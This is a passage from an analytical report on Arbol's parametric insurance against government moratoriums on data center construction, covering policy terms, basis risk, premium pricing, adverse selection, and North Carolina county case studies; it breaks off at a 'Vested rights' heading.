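# Arbol's insurance against data center construction moratoriums

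## What Arbol sells and what ordinary insurance leaves out

Arbol, an insurer in New York, launched Data Center Regulatory Moratorium Cover on October 20, 2026. The policy is for companies that build data centers and for the lenders and investors who finance them. If a government halts construction for longer than an agreed period, Arbol pays the buyer a fixed sum set when they signed the policy.

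A moratorium is a temporary government halt on approving or building a class of projects. In the United States, counties and cities make most land-use decisions, so a majority vote on a county board can be enough to impose one. States can impose them too. The risk falls on the developer, the company that secures the site, permits and financing for a data center and has it built. Its customer is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, which own or rent most big data centers. By the time a county votes, the developer may already have paid for land, engineering work and a place in the queue for electrical equipment, much of it with borrowed money. Interest on that money continues to accrue while the site sits idle.

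Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. The monitoring service Data Center Watch counted at least 106 projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first half of the year. McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*, described skeptical insurers as the newest obstacle for developers, who already faced hardware shortages, angry neighbors and slow permits.

### The known terms

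Most of the public detail about Arbol's policy comes from Claims Journal's *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg story by Coco Liu that appeared on the day of the launch. Developers and financiers can buy the policy to protect themselves against moratoriums that stop construction outright or temporarily. It pays an amount fixed in advance once a "covered action" has lasted longer than the policy's waiting period. A covered action is a government act that, under the policy's wording, counts toward the trigger, the event that makes the policy pay.

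Arbol offers the policy nationwide, at premiums that vary sharply with location, permit type and the project's exposure. It does not sell the policy where a moratorium is already active, saying the cost would be prohibitive. An insurer that covers a near-certain event has to charge close to the full payout, which leaves the customer little reason to buy.

The product's name comes from *Data centre*, Reinsurance News' running page of trade news, which called the cover the first of its kind. Like Bloomberg, it describes the trigger as a covered government action that takes effect and remains in force beyond the waiting period. If both paraphrases are accurate, a proposal alone would not trigger the cover. A county board could debate a moratorium for eight months and scare off a project's lenders without starting the waiting period. This is an inference from two journalists' summaries, and the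 policy's wording may be broader or narrower.

The launch reports do not give the maximum payment, the premium for any site or the length of the waiting period. They do not define a covered action precisely enough to establish whether it includes a planning office that simply stops processing applications. They also do not name the company that would pay claims, or state whether a developer and its lender can both insure the same site, or whether a buyer must show a loss to collect.

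Arbol began approaching customers through brokers in September. Its chief executive, Siddhartha Jha, told Bloomberg that companies representing tens of billions of dollars in data center construction had lined up to buy. That figure is the value of the projects and gives little indication of the amount of insurance. A developer seeking $40 million of cover for a $5 billion campus would add $5 billion to the total. Bloomberg did not report how many policies, if any, Arbol had sold.

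### Arbol and the companies behind it

Jha came to insurance from trading. According to Arbol's *What AI-Native Insurance Actually Looks Like* (2026), he spent more than 13 years in interest rates and commodities, including time as a vice president at J.P. Morgan and time running a portfolio of agricultural futures worth over $100 million. He also worked as a strategist at the hedge fund firm Citadel, according to Bloomberg. Arbol was founded in 2018 and first sold crop policies to farmers and farm businesses, with payouts based on measurements of weather or yield. It has since added hurricanes, wildfire and other hazards. One of its larger known payouts came after Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024. Arbol paid $20 million within a month of landfall to insurers that had bought storm protection, according to Reinsurance News' running page *Arbol*.

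Arbol's premiums grew from $2 million in 2020, when it began offering insurance, to roughly $225 million in 2025, and Jha expects them to double in 2026. These figures may overstate the company's experience with unusual risks, because part of the growth probably came from ordinary home insurance. In April 2024, an Arbol subsidiary called Lilypad agreed to buy Centauri, a Florida-based group that specialized in property catastrophe insurance. Centauri had about 26,000 policies in force and $79 million in written premium at the end of 2021, according to Florida figures cited by Insurance Journal (2024). Arbol's published totals do not separate Centauri's business from the rest.

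The moratorium policy is part of Arbol's move into data center finance. A month after launching it, Arbol introduced a second product, which covers the risk that graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, lose their resale value (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*).

Bloomberg calls Arbol an insurer, which is accurate for part of its business. Arbol's Lilypad is an admitted carrier, a state-licensed insurance company that pays claims from its own funds, and it operates in nine coastal states. In much of its other business, Arbol designs the policy, sets the price and finds the customer, while another company is responsible for paying claims. A firm that does this under authority from an insurer is called a managing general agent. It need not risk its own capital on claims, although it does risk its reputation.

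The record of Arbol's earlier products points mostly to this second arrangement:

- In 2021 it opened a Bermuda unit to arrange reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. Insurance Journal (2021) described the unit as a registered insurance agent.
- In 2023 it launched weather policies in the United States with Beazley, a specialist insurer. The broker Guy Carpenter had the job of securing the capacity, meaning the capital that would back them, according to FF News.
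- Its London arm, opened the same year, is itself a managing general agent. A syndicate at Lloyd's, the London market where groups of investors back insurance risks, supports its products, as reported in Insurance Age's *Parametric climate risk insurer Arbol launches UK MGA*.
- When Arbol (2025) announced a wildfire policy with limits of up to $10 million, it named another Lloyd's syndicate, Somers, as the backer.

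The reports do not state who backs the moratorium policy. Arbol's general description of itself in *The Future Is Insured* refers to "flexible, dedicated risk capacity" without naming any company. Lilypad looks unlikely to be the sole carrier, since it sells mainly property cover in nine states and Arbol offers the moratorium policy in every state. Outside insurers or reinsurers probably carry most of the risk, perhaps with Arbol keeping a share. A bank lending against the policy would therefore be relying on the finances of a company that has not been publicly named.

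### Payment for an event and payment for a loss

The trade press calls Arbol's cover parametric insurance (Evans, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*). Parametric insurance pays a sum fixed in advance when a defined event occurs, whatever the actual loss, and the policy terms Bloomberg reported fit that definition.

Ordinary property insurance works by indemnity, which means it reimburses a loss that the buyer can prove. After a fire, the owner assesses the damage and files a claim. The insurer reviews the claim and sends an adjuster to check it. Once the assessment is complete, the insurer pays the proven loss minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit, so any dispute over the size of the loss can change the payment.

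A parametric policy takes *L* out of the formula. Suppose the policy promises a sum *S* once a moratorium has been in force for more than *w* days. If *D* is the number of days it has in fact been in force, then:

- payment = *S* if *D* is greater than *w*
- payment = 0 otherwise

The policy pays without anyone having to establish what the delay cost. DLA Piper's *Peruvian insurance authority proposes a regulation on parametric insurance* (2026) describes such insurance as replacing the usual adjustment of the loss with verifiable data on an event, measured against a threshold in the policy. Speed is the main attraction. In its own comparison, Arbol lists two steps, checking third-party data and paying, and promises payment in as little as two weeks after the check.

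Weather suits this design because instruments such as rain gauges measure it, and neither the farmer nor the insurer can do much to change the reading. A moratorium also leaves a public record, with a text, an adoption date and usually an expiry date. But someone still has to decide whether the text halts construction on a particular parcel, and lawyers can disagree about that. Arbol advertises its climate policies as leaving no room for disputes, a promise that would be harder to keep for a policy that depends on a zoning ordinance.

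Dropping *L* from the formula creates basis risk, the chance that the payment will be larger or smaller than the buyer's actual loss. If a county lifts its moratorium two days before the waiting period ends, but the developer has already lost its tenant, the developer has a large loss and receives no payment. If a moratorium lasts a year, but late electrical equipment would have stalled the project anyway, the developer is paid for a delay that cost it almost nothing. Indemnity insurance can also leave part of a loss with the owner through limits and deductibles, but it is not meant to pay more than the loss, whereas a parametric policy can pay more.

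Such a policy traditionally differs from a bet because the buyer has an insurable interest, meaning a real stake in the event. Under New York's insurance law, for instance, an insurance contract depends on a chance event that would harm a material interest of the buyer. A developer with money in a site has such an interest, and so does a bank whose loan depends on the site opening on time. A hedge fund that merely expects a county to vote for a moratorium does not, and would need a different kind of contract. Arbol aims its policy at developers and financiers, which is consistent with this rule. Insurers that sell parametric policies often address the requirement by setting the payment near a reasonable estimate of the buyer's possible loss, or by requiring a short signed statement that a loss occurred. It is not clear from the reports whether Arbol does either.

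### Why construction policies do not answer a county vote

Jha told Bloomberg that for developers facing the risk of a moratorium, "until now there was no way to transfer it." He says mainstream policies pay only when property is physically damaged. Lawyers who advise policyholders describe standard policies in largely the same way.

Builders' risk insurance is the basic policy for a construction site. Oehninger and Nemeroff explain in *Key insurance coverage considerations for AI data centers* that it generally covers physical loss or damage to the structures, materials, equipment and machinery during the work. Depending on its wording, it may also cover those items in storage or transit. A commercial property policy takes over after completion. According to Morgan Lewis' *The AI data center boom* (2025), it also covers physical loss or damage, as well as the resulting loss of income.

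Some builders' risk policies also include delay in start-up cover, which pays for income lost when insured physical damage delays opening. Suppose a fire destroys a building's transformers and the replacements take five months to arrive. The builders' risk policy pays for the transformers, and the delay cover pays for the income the developer would have earned in those months, less a deductible usually counted in days. If the county board instead votes for a five-month moratorium, the opening slips by just as long and the bank charges the same interest, but neither cover pays because there is no insured physical damage.

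Insurers cover construction delays, but only those that result from damage. Insurance Journal's *Marsh Launches €1B Facility for Data Center Construction Projects* (2025) describes an arrangement by the broker Marsh that offers British and European projects up to €350 million for delay in start-up, on top of €1 billion for construction. Bracewell's *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026) calls delay cover essential because a finished data center can start earning at once, but says buyers often negotiate it as an afterthought.

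Insurers have started to relax the damage requirement for data centers, mostly for weather. Zurich's program combines up to $2 billion of builders' risk capacity with a small parametric part for non-physical losses from rain and wind, which pays up to an average of $50,000 a day and $1 million in total (Business Insurance, *Zurich launches data center insurance program*). Descartes Underwriting offers up to $140 million of parametric cover, which *Descartes Launches Parametric Insurance Protection of Up to $140M for Data Centers* presents as a supplement to property insurance at sites exposed to natural catastrophes. The damage requirement also causes difficulty after a data center opens, because an outage can cost the operator a lot of money without visibly harming the building. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, treats the question of who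 pays for an outage as unsettled.

Policies often insure against "physical loss or damage", and a developer could argue that a moratorium causes a physical loss because the owner can no longer build on the site. Most American courts rejected a similar argument from businesses over pandemic closures. Many property policies also contain a clause for orders by a civil authority, but it typically applies only if damage to nearby property prompted the order. A vote about noise, water or electricity bills would not meet that condition. Policy wording is also unlikely to become more favorable to developers, since McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) warns data center companies of a hardening market and new exclusions.

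Political risk insurance is the other obvious candidate, since the loss comes from a political decision. Jha told Bloomberg that it usually protects against expropriation by foreign states and does not cover votes by suburban county boards. He has a product to sell, and the Bloomberg story cites no second source on this point, but his description generally fits the market. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's political risk insurer, covers cross-border investments, so a Virginia developer building in Virginia would not qualify. Even for a foreign investor, the agency's founding convention excludes from expropriation any non-discriminatory measures of general application that governments normally take to regulate economic activity. A county moratorium on all large data centers looks very much like such a measure. Private insurers occasionally write broader policies.

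Developers can shift some of the risk without insurance. A developer can take an option on land and buy it only after the permits arrive, which leaves the landowner with the loss if they never do. It can also negotiate a lease that postpones the opening date when a government causes the delay, so that the tenant shares the cost. These agreements are fairly common in property development, so "no way to transfer it" slightly overstates the problem. But they require a landowner or tenant willing to accept the risk, and they don't help a developer that has already bought the land and signed a lease with a fixed deadline.

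### Whether the cover can fill the gap

Bloomberg asked one outside expert, Robert Hartwig, about the product. Hartwig, who directs the Risk and Uncertainty Management Center at the University of South Carolina, thought it "could go a long way" toward calming AI investors who seem increasingly jittery, but would be "difficult to roll out rapidly" because it is new and each policy has to match risks that differ greatly from place to place.

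His first judgment makes sense especially for lenders. A lender can accept a delay if somebody keeps paying the interest, and a fixed sum that arrives soon after the waiting period could cover that. The payment should reassure lenders less when they mainly fear that the project will never open, because a sum sized for several months of interest would not repay a construction loan.

What is known of Arbol's method supports Hartwig on speed. The company looks at local conditions such as water, grid capacity and a jurisdiction's past treatment of data centers, and adapts the terms to each project. Adapting the terms may take longer than pricing the policy. Neighboring counties can use different permits for the same kind of building, and a policy that names the wrong permit could fail to cover the action that stops the work. Jha's account of eager demand does not really contradict this, because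 many buyers can show interest well before anyone has agreed on wording.

### An example policy and four questions

A hypothetical one-year policy might pay $40 million if a moratorium binds the insured site for more than 90 days. These figures are illustrative, because the reports don't state Arbol's actual limits, waiting periods or terms. The payout is four times the top limit of Arbol's wildfire product but well below what Descartes offers data centers for natural hazards, so it is within the range of parametric cover on the market.

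Suppose also, for illustration, that each day of delay costs the developer $250,000 in interest, idle contractors and lost rent. The table compares that loss with the payment, excluding the premium.

| Length of the halt | Developer's loss | Payment | Payment minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $15 million | $0 | −$15 million |
| 90 days | $22.5 million | $0 | −$22.5 million |
| 91 days | $22.75 million | $40 million | +$17.25 million |
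| 160 days | $40 million | $40 million | $0 |
| 365 days | $91.25 million | $40 million | −$51.25 million |

The payment equals the loss only if the halt lasts exactly 160 days. After 90 days, the buyer has an uncovered loss of $22.5 million; on the ninety-first, the payment exceeds the loss by more than $17 million. A policy could reduce that jump by paying in monthly installments for as long as the halt continued, and Bloomberg's phrase "a predetermined amount" does not rule out such a schedule. If a county adopts a moratorium in the eleventh month of the one-year term, the ninety-first day falls after the policy has expired, so the wording has to make clear whether the buyer still collects.

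Four questions test any government action against a policy like this one.

1. Is this a covered action? A formal moratorium on data center construction is the plain case. A temporary stop on one type of permit, a governor's order that adds a review, or a utility's refusal to connect new customers might delay a project just as long without being a government halt on construction.

2. Does it bind the insured project? Many moratoriums stop new applications and leave approved projects alone. A developer may also have vested rights, its legal protection, once far enough along, from later changes in land-use rules. In either case the moratorium can be front-page news in the county while work on the insured site continues.

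3. Does it outlast the waiting period? The answer depends on when the clock starts, which could be the vote, the date the measure takes effect, or the day the developer would otherwise have begun work. It also depends on what happens if a court suspends the measure on day 70, or if the county lets it lapse and passes another a week later.

4. Does the payment match the loss? A developer that has only optioned its land may lose little in a six-month halt, while one with a signed lease and a construction loan may lose the tenant in the first month. A lender on the same site could come through unharmed for as long as the developer kept up its payments, and then face the loss of most of its loan if the developer gave up.

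## How the price is set and where it can go wrong

To price a moratorium policy, an insurer has to estimate how likely a government is to halt work at a particular site and how long the halt would last. Arbol has not published its model. According to Claims Journal, the company looks at four kinds of local data: water availability, grid capacity, power rates and the jurisdiction's past approach to data centers. Why each might help has to be inferred, but local governments usually give reasons for adopting a moratorium, which offer some guidance. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) catalogs 222 moratoriums, nearly all local, that governments in 30 states had adopted or proposed by April 2026. About 207 of them cover data centers.

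### The four inputs

Many large data centers use water for cooling, so a water shortage gives officials a reason to refuse any developer, regardless of its conduct. In August 2026, Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water when it adopted a moratorium through 2031, although nobody had proposed a project there (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

Grid capacity works in a similar way. A village or county with little spare power may have to accept new lines and substations to serve one customer. The Ohio village of Lordstown cited electric load, water demand and infrastructure when it passed a moratorium in January 2026. But a weak grid can also stop a project without a vote. From 2023 to 2025, the utility AEP Ohio refused new requests to connect very large customers, and such a refusal might not trigger the policy. An insurer that uses grid data therefore has to separate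 the delays it would cover from those it wouldn't.

Rising power bills anger people who live miles from the site. DeKalb County, Georgia, listed possible rate increases among its reasons for a 100-day moratorium in July 2025. But high rates can lead an insurer to overestimate the risk of a local moratorium. In Virginia, Dominion Energy asked for an increase of about 15%, partly because of demand from data centers, but the state's highest court has held that local governments have no power to adopt moratoriums. Pennsylvania's highest court has ruled the same way, and a 2025 West Virginia law bars municipalities from using moratoriums against data centers. A sensible model has to include state law, which can bring the risk from a county board close to zero without changing the risk from the state legislature. Bloomberg's list does not mention state law, but Arbol may include it under a jurisdiction's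 past treatment of data centers.

A local government's past treatment of data centers looks like the most useful input and the hardest to interpret. DeKalb County has extended its moratorium several times. The city of Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had finished writing a new zoning district. Both have imposed a moratorium, but Mason now has rules and less reason to impose another. A clean record can also mislead, since it may only mean that no developer has applied. In the 348 legal texts that Bommarito analyzed in detail, the most common trigger was a gap in the zoning code, which about 40% cited as a primary finding. An insurer could check for such a gap by reading the code, before anyone in the county has taken a position on data centers.

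The type of permit affects the premium too, since a developer that still needs a rezoning is probably more exposed than one that holds all its permits.

### From a probability to a premium

An insurer can combine its estimates in a short formula:

expected payout = *p* × *q* × *S*

Here *p* is the chance that a moratorium binds the insured site during the policy's term, *q* is the chance that such a moratorium outlasts the waiting period, and *S* is the fixed payment, which is $40 million in the example policy. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 3% and *q* is 80%:

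3% × 80% × $40 million = $960,000

The expected payout is the average the insurer would pay per policy if it sold a great many identical ones, though any single policy pays either nothing or $40 million. The insurer has to charge more than this average to pay brokers and staff, hold capital for bad years and make a profit. If it charges 1.8 times the expected payout, another invented figure, the premium is about $1.73 million, or 4.3% of the $40 million payment. That multiple is fairly modest for a new risk. Investors in catastrophe bonds, which pass hurricane and earthquake risk to the financial markets, have often received more than twice the expected loss.

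The next table keeps the premium at $1.73 million and changes the true value of *p*.

| True chance that a moratorium binds the site | Expected payout | Left from the premium, before expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.32 million | $1.41 million |
| 3% | $0.96 million | $0.77 million |
| 5.4% | $1.73 million | $0 |
| 6% | $1.92 million | −$0.19 million |
| 20% | $6.40 million | −$4.67 million |

If the true chance is 6%, the insurer loses about $190,000 per policy on average before expenses. If expenses take a quarter of the premium, it starts losing money when *p* passes about 4%, so underestimating *p* by one percentage point is enough to remove the profit.

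Errors in *q* matter less. It starts at 80% and cannot exceed 100%, so underestimating it can raise the expected payout by at most a quarter. The data on *q* are also better. Among 154 moratoriums with a stated length, Bommarito found a median of 365 days, and the most common lengths overall were six months and one year. Most would outlast a 90-day waiting period if they ran in full, but the 90-day pauses in Douglas and Troup counties in Georgia would end just before a payment was due unless the counties extended them. A 180-day waiting period would lower *q* considerably, because so many moratoriums run for six months. An insurer that is unsure of *p* can therefore partly protect itself with a longer waiting period.

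### What the public counts measure

To estimate *p* from experience, an insurer needs to know how many sites were at risk in a given year and how many of those became subject to a moratorium. No public source appears to give either number.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs that tracks grassroots opposition to data centers. It counted at least 106 projects, worth about $198 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. A refused rezoning, a lawsuit, a developer's withdrawal or a moratorium can each block or delay a project, but only the moratorium clearly fits Arbol's trigger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the free summary for the first quarter, does not divide the projects by cause or explain how long a delay must last to count. 10a Labs sells the project-level data, so the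 number of the 106 projects stopped by moratoriums is not public and could be a small minority or most of them.

Even with the full data, some cases would be hard to classify. In Howell Township, Michigan, a proposal for a $1 billion campus backed by Meta led to a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. That project could count as a moratorium or as a withdrawal. An insurer would also have to decide whether a moratorium still applies to a site the developer has abandoned.

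The quarterly figures match the reported dollar total but not the reported number of projects. Data Center Watch reported at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter and 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second, according to Purnell (2026), in *New Data Centers Worth $68 Billion Disrupted in US, Data Show*. These add up to $198 billion and 120 projects, but the reported number of projects is 106. Counting 14 projects only once would explain the lower number, but the dollar total should then be lower too. Neither Bloomberg story explains the difference.

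The dollar figures also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Data Center Watch (2025) put the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, more than all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. A single campus can change such a total substantially, as one proposal in Coweta County, Georgia, was worth about $17 billion. Project counts are more useful for pricing a policy that pays the same sum per site, but they depend heavily on what is counted. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Data Center Watch's wider category reached 75 for that quarter alone.

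Bommarito's catalogue comes closer to the insured event because it lists moratoriums themselves. The online edition of *Moratorium Nation* (2026) classed 148 of its 222 entries as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded. Columbia Law School cites another tracker that lists at least 100 adopted data center moratoriums. The two lists may differ in their dates and in what they include. Neither shows how many projects each moratorium stopped. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposals when it adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026, so that moratorium would probably have produced no claims. A moratorium in a county with three sites under development could produce three claims.

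The estimate of *p* depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Bommarito recorded 130 moratoriums in the first four months of 2026, or about 390 a year. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so the yearly chance for an average one would be about 1%. But most of those places will never attract a large data center. Purnell reports that the 45 projects disrupted in the second quarter were equal to more than half of all the new large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. That share is surely too high for *p*, because it includes every kind of obstruction and a group that studies opposition may notice contested projects first. The 3% in the example falls between these two figures, and so would 10%. Arbol may have better private data, or may have bought Data Center Watch's, but the public data are not enough to determine which estimate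 is right.

### How far the comparison with weather holds

Jha told Bloomberg that insuring against moratoriums is "not that dissimilar to what we have done in climate risks," and that Arbol has stayed profitable by covering weather that many mainstream insurers consider uninsurable. He is not very worried about more bans. He expects political attitudes to keep changing, says hyperscalers are getting better at winning over communities, and points out that many data centers do get built.

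Experience with weather insurance helps somewhat in pricing moratorium policies. A wildfire policy and a moratorium policy both cover an unlikely event with a large payment, and both depend on local conditions that a national average would hide. Weather insurers have also learned from climate change not to rely on old averages. A month before the launch, Jha argued that the building boom would force insurers to change their methods, as reported in *Data centre build-out will force industry to rethink approaches to risk modeling* (Willard, 2026). But experience with weather helps less when the record of moratoriums is this short.

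Arbol draws its climate data from public bodies such as NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's record of Atlantic hurricanes goes back to 1851, so an insurer can test a hurricane model by fitting it to one half of the record and checking it against the other. Data center moratoriums hardly existed before 2022, and of the 213 in Bommarito's catalogue with a known date, 189 came in 2025 or the first four months of 2026. Almost all the evidence on moratoriums therefore comes from sixteen months of a single building boom, and there is no earlier boom to compare it with.

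The rate is also changing quickly, from about five moratoriums a month in 2025 to more than 32 a month in early 2026, calculated from Bommarito's figures. Few weather risks change that fast within a year. Suppose an insurer had used the 2025 record to set *p* at 3%, and the risk at each site then rose in the same proportion. The true figure would have been close to 20%, and the insurer would have lost, on average, well over $4 million on each example policy. The risk at individual sites may have risen much less, because developers were also proposing more projects.

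Politics can also reverse within weeks. Texas's governor paused approvals during his election campaign and lifted the pause after he lost (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Less than three weeks after Arbol's launch, the midterm elections had left about 40% of planned US capacity in states that wanted a pause (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*). An insurer that had sold a one-year policy at a fixed premium in October could not have raised the premium until the policy expired. Annual renewal lets the insurer update the premium, but it leaves the developer, whose project takes several years, with the risk that next year's cover will be much more expensive.

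The largest difference is that people choose to adopt moratoriums. A proposed data center can cause the moratorium that stops it, whereas building a house doesn't make a hurricane more likely to hit the street. Bommarito traces each regional cluster to one or more large proposals. In Monroe County, Georgia, nearly 900 residents attended a hearing on proposed data centers, and a moratorium followed. So a site's risk depends partly on the size of the insured project, and a low-risk county can become a risky one on the day the plans become public.

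Governments also copy and react to one another. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. In Michigan, moratoriums spread from two townships in November 2025 to about 34 communities by April. An insurer that treated those places as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of several claims at once, a problem called accumulation. Some decisions need no local vote. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes a governor's request as a de facto moratorium, and an insurer studying only county boards would have had little reason to expect the request.

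Developers' choices can also lower the risk, as Jha's remark about hyperscalers implies. A developer can bury its power lines, pay for a new substation or choose a cooling system that uses less water, whereas it can't make a storm less likely. An insurer could charge a lower premium to developers who take such steps, which would also reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. The launch reports do not mention such a discount.

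### Buyers who know more than the insurer

An insurer can estimate the average risk correctly and still lose money because of adverse selection, the tendency of buyers who know they are at high risk to buy the most cover.

Suppose an insurer can't tell which sites are riskier. The true value of *p* is 1% at half of them and 5% at the other half. The average is 3%, so the insurer offers everyone the example policy for $1.73 million. A developer at a safe site would pay more than five times its expected payout of $320,000, so it will probably decline. A developer at a risky site has an expected payout of $1.6 million and gets a good deal. If only the risky half buys, the insurer has about $130,000 per policy left for expenses and profit, instead of the $770,000 it planned for. It can raise the price, but then the least risky of the remaining customers may leave too.

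Insurers usually address this problem by pricing each site separately. With the same multiple of 1.8, the premium would be $576,000 for the safe site and $2.88 million for the risky one, and the cover might be worth buying for both. Arbol's premiums vary sharply, which is consistent with this approach. Arbol also refuses to sell cover where a moratorium is already active, which removes the most extreme cases.

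The exclusion, as Bloomberg describes it, leaves a gap between the first rumor of a moratorium and its adoption. Bommarito's catalogue listed 24 moratoriums as pending or proposed in April, and developers in those places had reason to seek cover. Property insurers have a similar problem with hurricanes and commonly stop selling new cover once a storm approaches. Insurers and buyers can both see a storm coming, but a developer may notice early signs of a moratorium that the insurer can't see, such as a phone call from a planning director or a commissioner who has stopped returning messages.

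Developers also tend to know about their own projects long before the public does. Data Center Watch's September briefing lists nondisclosure agreements among the practices that have led to calls for more openness. A developer under such an agreement knows how much power and water it will request and can guess how the neighbors will react. A model based on water supplies and past votes would miss this information unless the insurer asked the developer for it.

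Insurers have several ways to learn what a developer knows about the risk of a moratorium, or to make that knowledge matter less. The application can require the developer to disclose its plans and its contacts with officials, and insurers can often cancel a policy if the buyer concealed something material. The policy can exclude any moratorium that a government proposes in the first month or two. The insurer can also require a developer to cover all its sites, not just the ones it is worried about. If banks made the cover a condition of every construction loan, developers with safe sites would have to buy it too, and risky sites would no longer be as overrepresented among those insured. It is not clear from the reports whether Arbol uses any of these methods.

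### Interest without reported sales

Adverse selection also makes Arbol's evidence of demand harder to interpret. The first companies to ask for a quote may be the ones with the riskiest sites, so strong interest could bring Arbol riskier customers as well as more business. The companies Jha describes, which have tens of billions of dollars of construction between them, have shown interest but may not have accepted a price. By early December 2026, about six weeks after the launch, neither Arbol nor the trade press appears to have reported a completed sale, though private contracts often go unannounced.

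Even if all that interest became sales, the business might be small at first. If $30 billion of construction were split into six campuses worth $5 billion each, and every developer bought the example policy, Arbol and its backers would collect about $10.4 million in premiums, compared with the roughly $225 million Arbol handled in 2025. They would promise to pay up to $240 million in return. One $40 million claim would use up nearly four years of those premiums.

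The insurer would also learn very little from six policies. If the true value of *p* were 3% and the sites were independent, the chance of a year with no payments on any of the six would be about 86%. If *p* were 6%, the chance would be about 74%. A first year without claims would therefore be likely whether the insurer had priced the risk correctly or charged too little to cover its losses.

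## County and city moratoriums

In early 2026, two North Carolina counties adopted one-year moratoriums on data centers under the same state law. Chatham County's moratorium applied to a 750-megawatt project that was partway through approval, and the developer sued. Rowan County's moratorium excluded one developer's land from the start. The two would have produced very different insurance claims, even though they would look the same in a national count.

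### Chatham County stops a project

ECO TIP West LLC, a land development company, owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres in a heavy-industry zone of Chatham County. It planned a data center there that would include cryptocurrency mining. In its *Complaint* (2026) against the county, the company says it had spent more than $11 million on the project before the moratorium. This is one side's account, but it quotes dated letters and emails, so the sequence of events is fairly clear.

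In October 2025, the utility Duke Energy wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. The company's lawyer told the county that without a letter by 5:30 p.m. on October 29, the project would lose its place in the queue for power. The planning department issued a "zoning interpretation" that day. The next day, the planning director confirmed that the zoning permitted the use "by right," which generally means elected officials don't have to approve it.

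The company says the county board did not discuss a moratorium in public until January 20, 2026. The board held a hearing on February 11. INDY Week reported that day that a vote would probably follow at once and that the ordinance would take effect immediately. The commissioners approved it unanimously, according to Crypto Craft's *North Carolina County Pauses Data Center, Crypto Mines*.

Chatham County (2026) announced that the ordinance halts the permitting of data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines in the county's unincorporated areas. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), the state page of Bommarito's catalog, lists the end date as February 11, 2027, but the ordinance ends sooner if the county adopts new zoning rules before then.

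ECO TIP West asked the board at the hearing to recognize its project as exempt under state law, and later asked the county attorney. The county refused, and the company sued on April 23, 71 days after the vote. A state judge exempted the project from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The ruling probably came after late July, because WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm alert covering events up to July 28, describes the suit without mentioning a decision. If so, the moratorium delayed the project by at least five and a half months.

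The county does not appear to have extended the moratorium. But in late October the chair of its board spoke at an event calling on the governor to halt data center construction statewide (Taylor 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*), so the project could still be halted a second time.

### Rowan County spares one

Rowan County's commissioners voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on April 20, 2026. Their hearing notice, issued two weeks earlier, exempted projects that state law protects from moratoriums and named seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte LLC. Residents had been most worried about a site of about 400 acres on Long Ferry Road, where preparation had already started. The exempt parcels are probably part of that site, in which case the moratorium could not stop the project that did most to prompt it.

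A project's location can also exempt it from a moratorium. In August, Yadkin County paused new data centers for two years, but two projects in the town of Yadkinville kept moving forward (Laissle (2026), in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium*). This is probably because towns in North Carolina usually control their own zoning.

Explicit exemptions like Rowan County's are unusual. Bommarito found none in 77% of the 348 legal texts he analyzed. But a text without exemptions may still not apply to some projects, because state law can protect a project that the county never mentioned. An insurer that read only the ordinance would overestimate how many sites it restricts.

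### Length and extensions

Bommarito's median of one year is consistent with later data. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, found that most moratoriums run for six to 18 months and that 12 months is the most common first term. The figures come from GatherGov, which sells monitoring of local government meetings. Among Chatham County's neighbors, Raleigh chose six months, Durham County nine and the town of Cary 18, according to WFAE (2026).

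GatherGov also provides what may be the only count of extensions. From January to early September 2026, it found 270 local governments that had adopted a moratorium, 25 that had extended one, five that had repealed one and three that had let one expire. Most of the moratoriums were too new to have reached their end date. Of the 33 that were extended, repealed or allowed to expire, about three-quarters were extended. The true rate could be quite different, because the sample is small and GatherGov used an AI model to classify the meeting records.

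Extensions can be much longer than the original term. DeKalb County's 100-day moratorium of July 2025 now runs through March 2027. Charlotte adopted a moratorium in June 2026, and in October the council extended it to as late as October 18, 2027 (City of Charlotte, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

State law can limit how long a moratorium lasts. California allows an emergency moratorium of 45 days at first, with extensions up to a total of two years. A policy with a 90-day waiting period would never pay there unless it counted the extension as part of the same covered action. North Carolina bars an extension unless the local government has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to deal with the problem it set out to study.

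A permanent ban can also replace a moratorium, as happened in Monterey Park, California, in June 2026, when more than 88% of voters approved one. A policy that covered only temporary halts might not count days after the ban took effect, even though the developer still could not build.

### Vested rights

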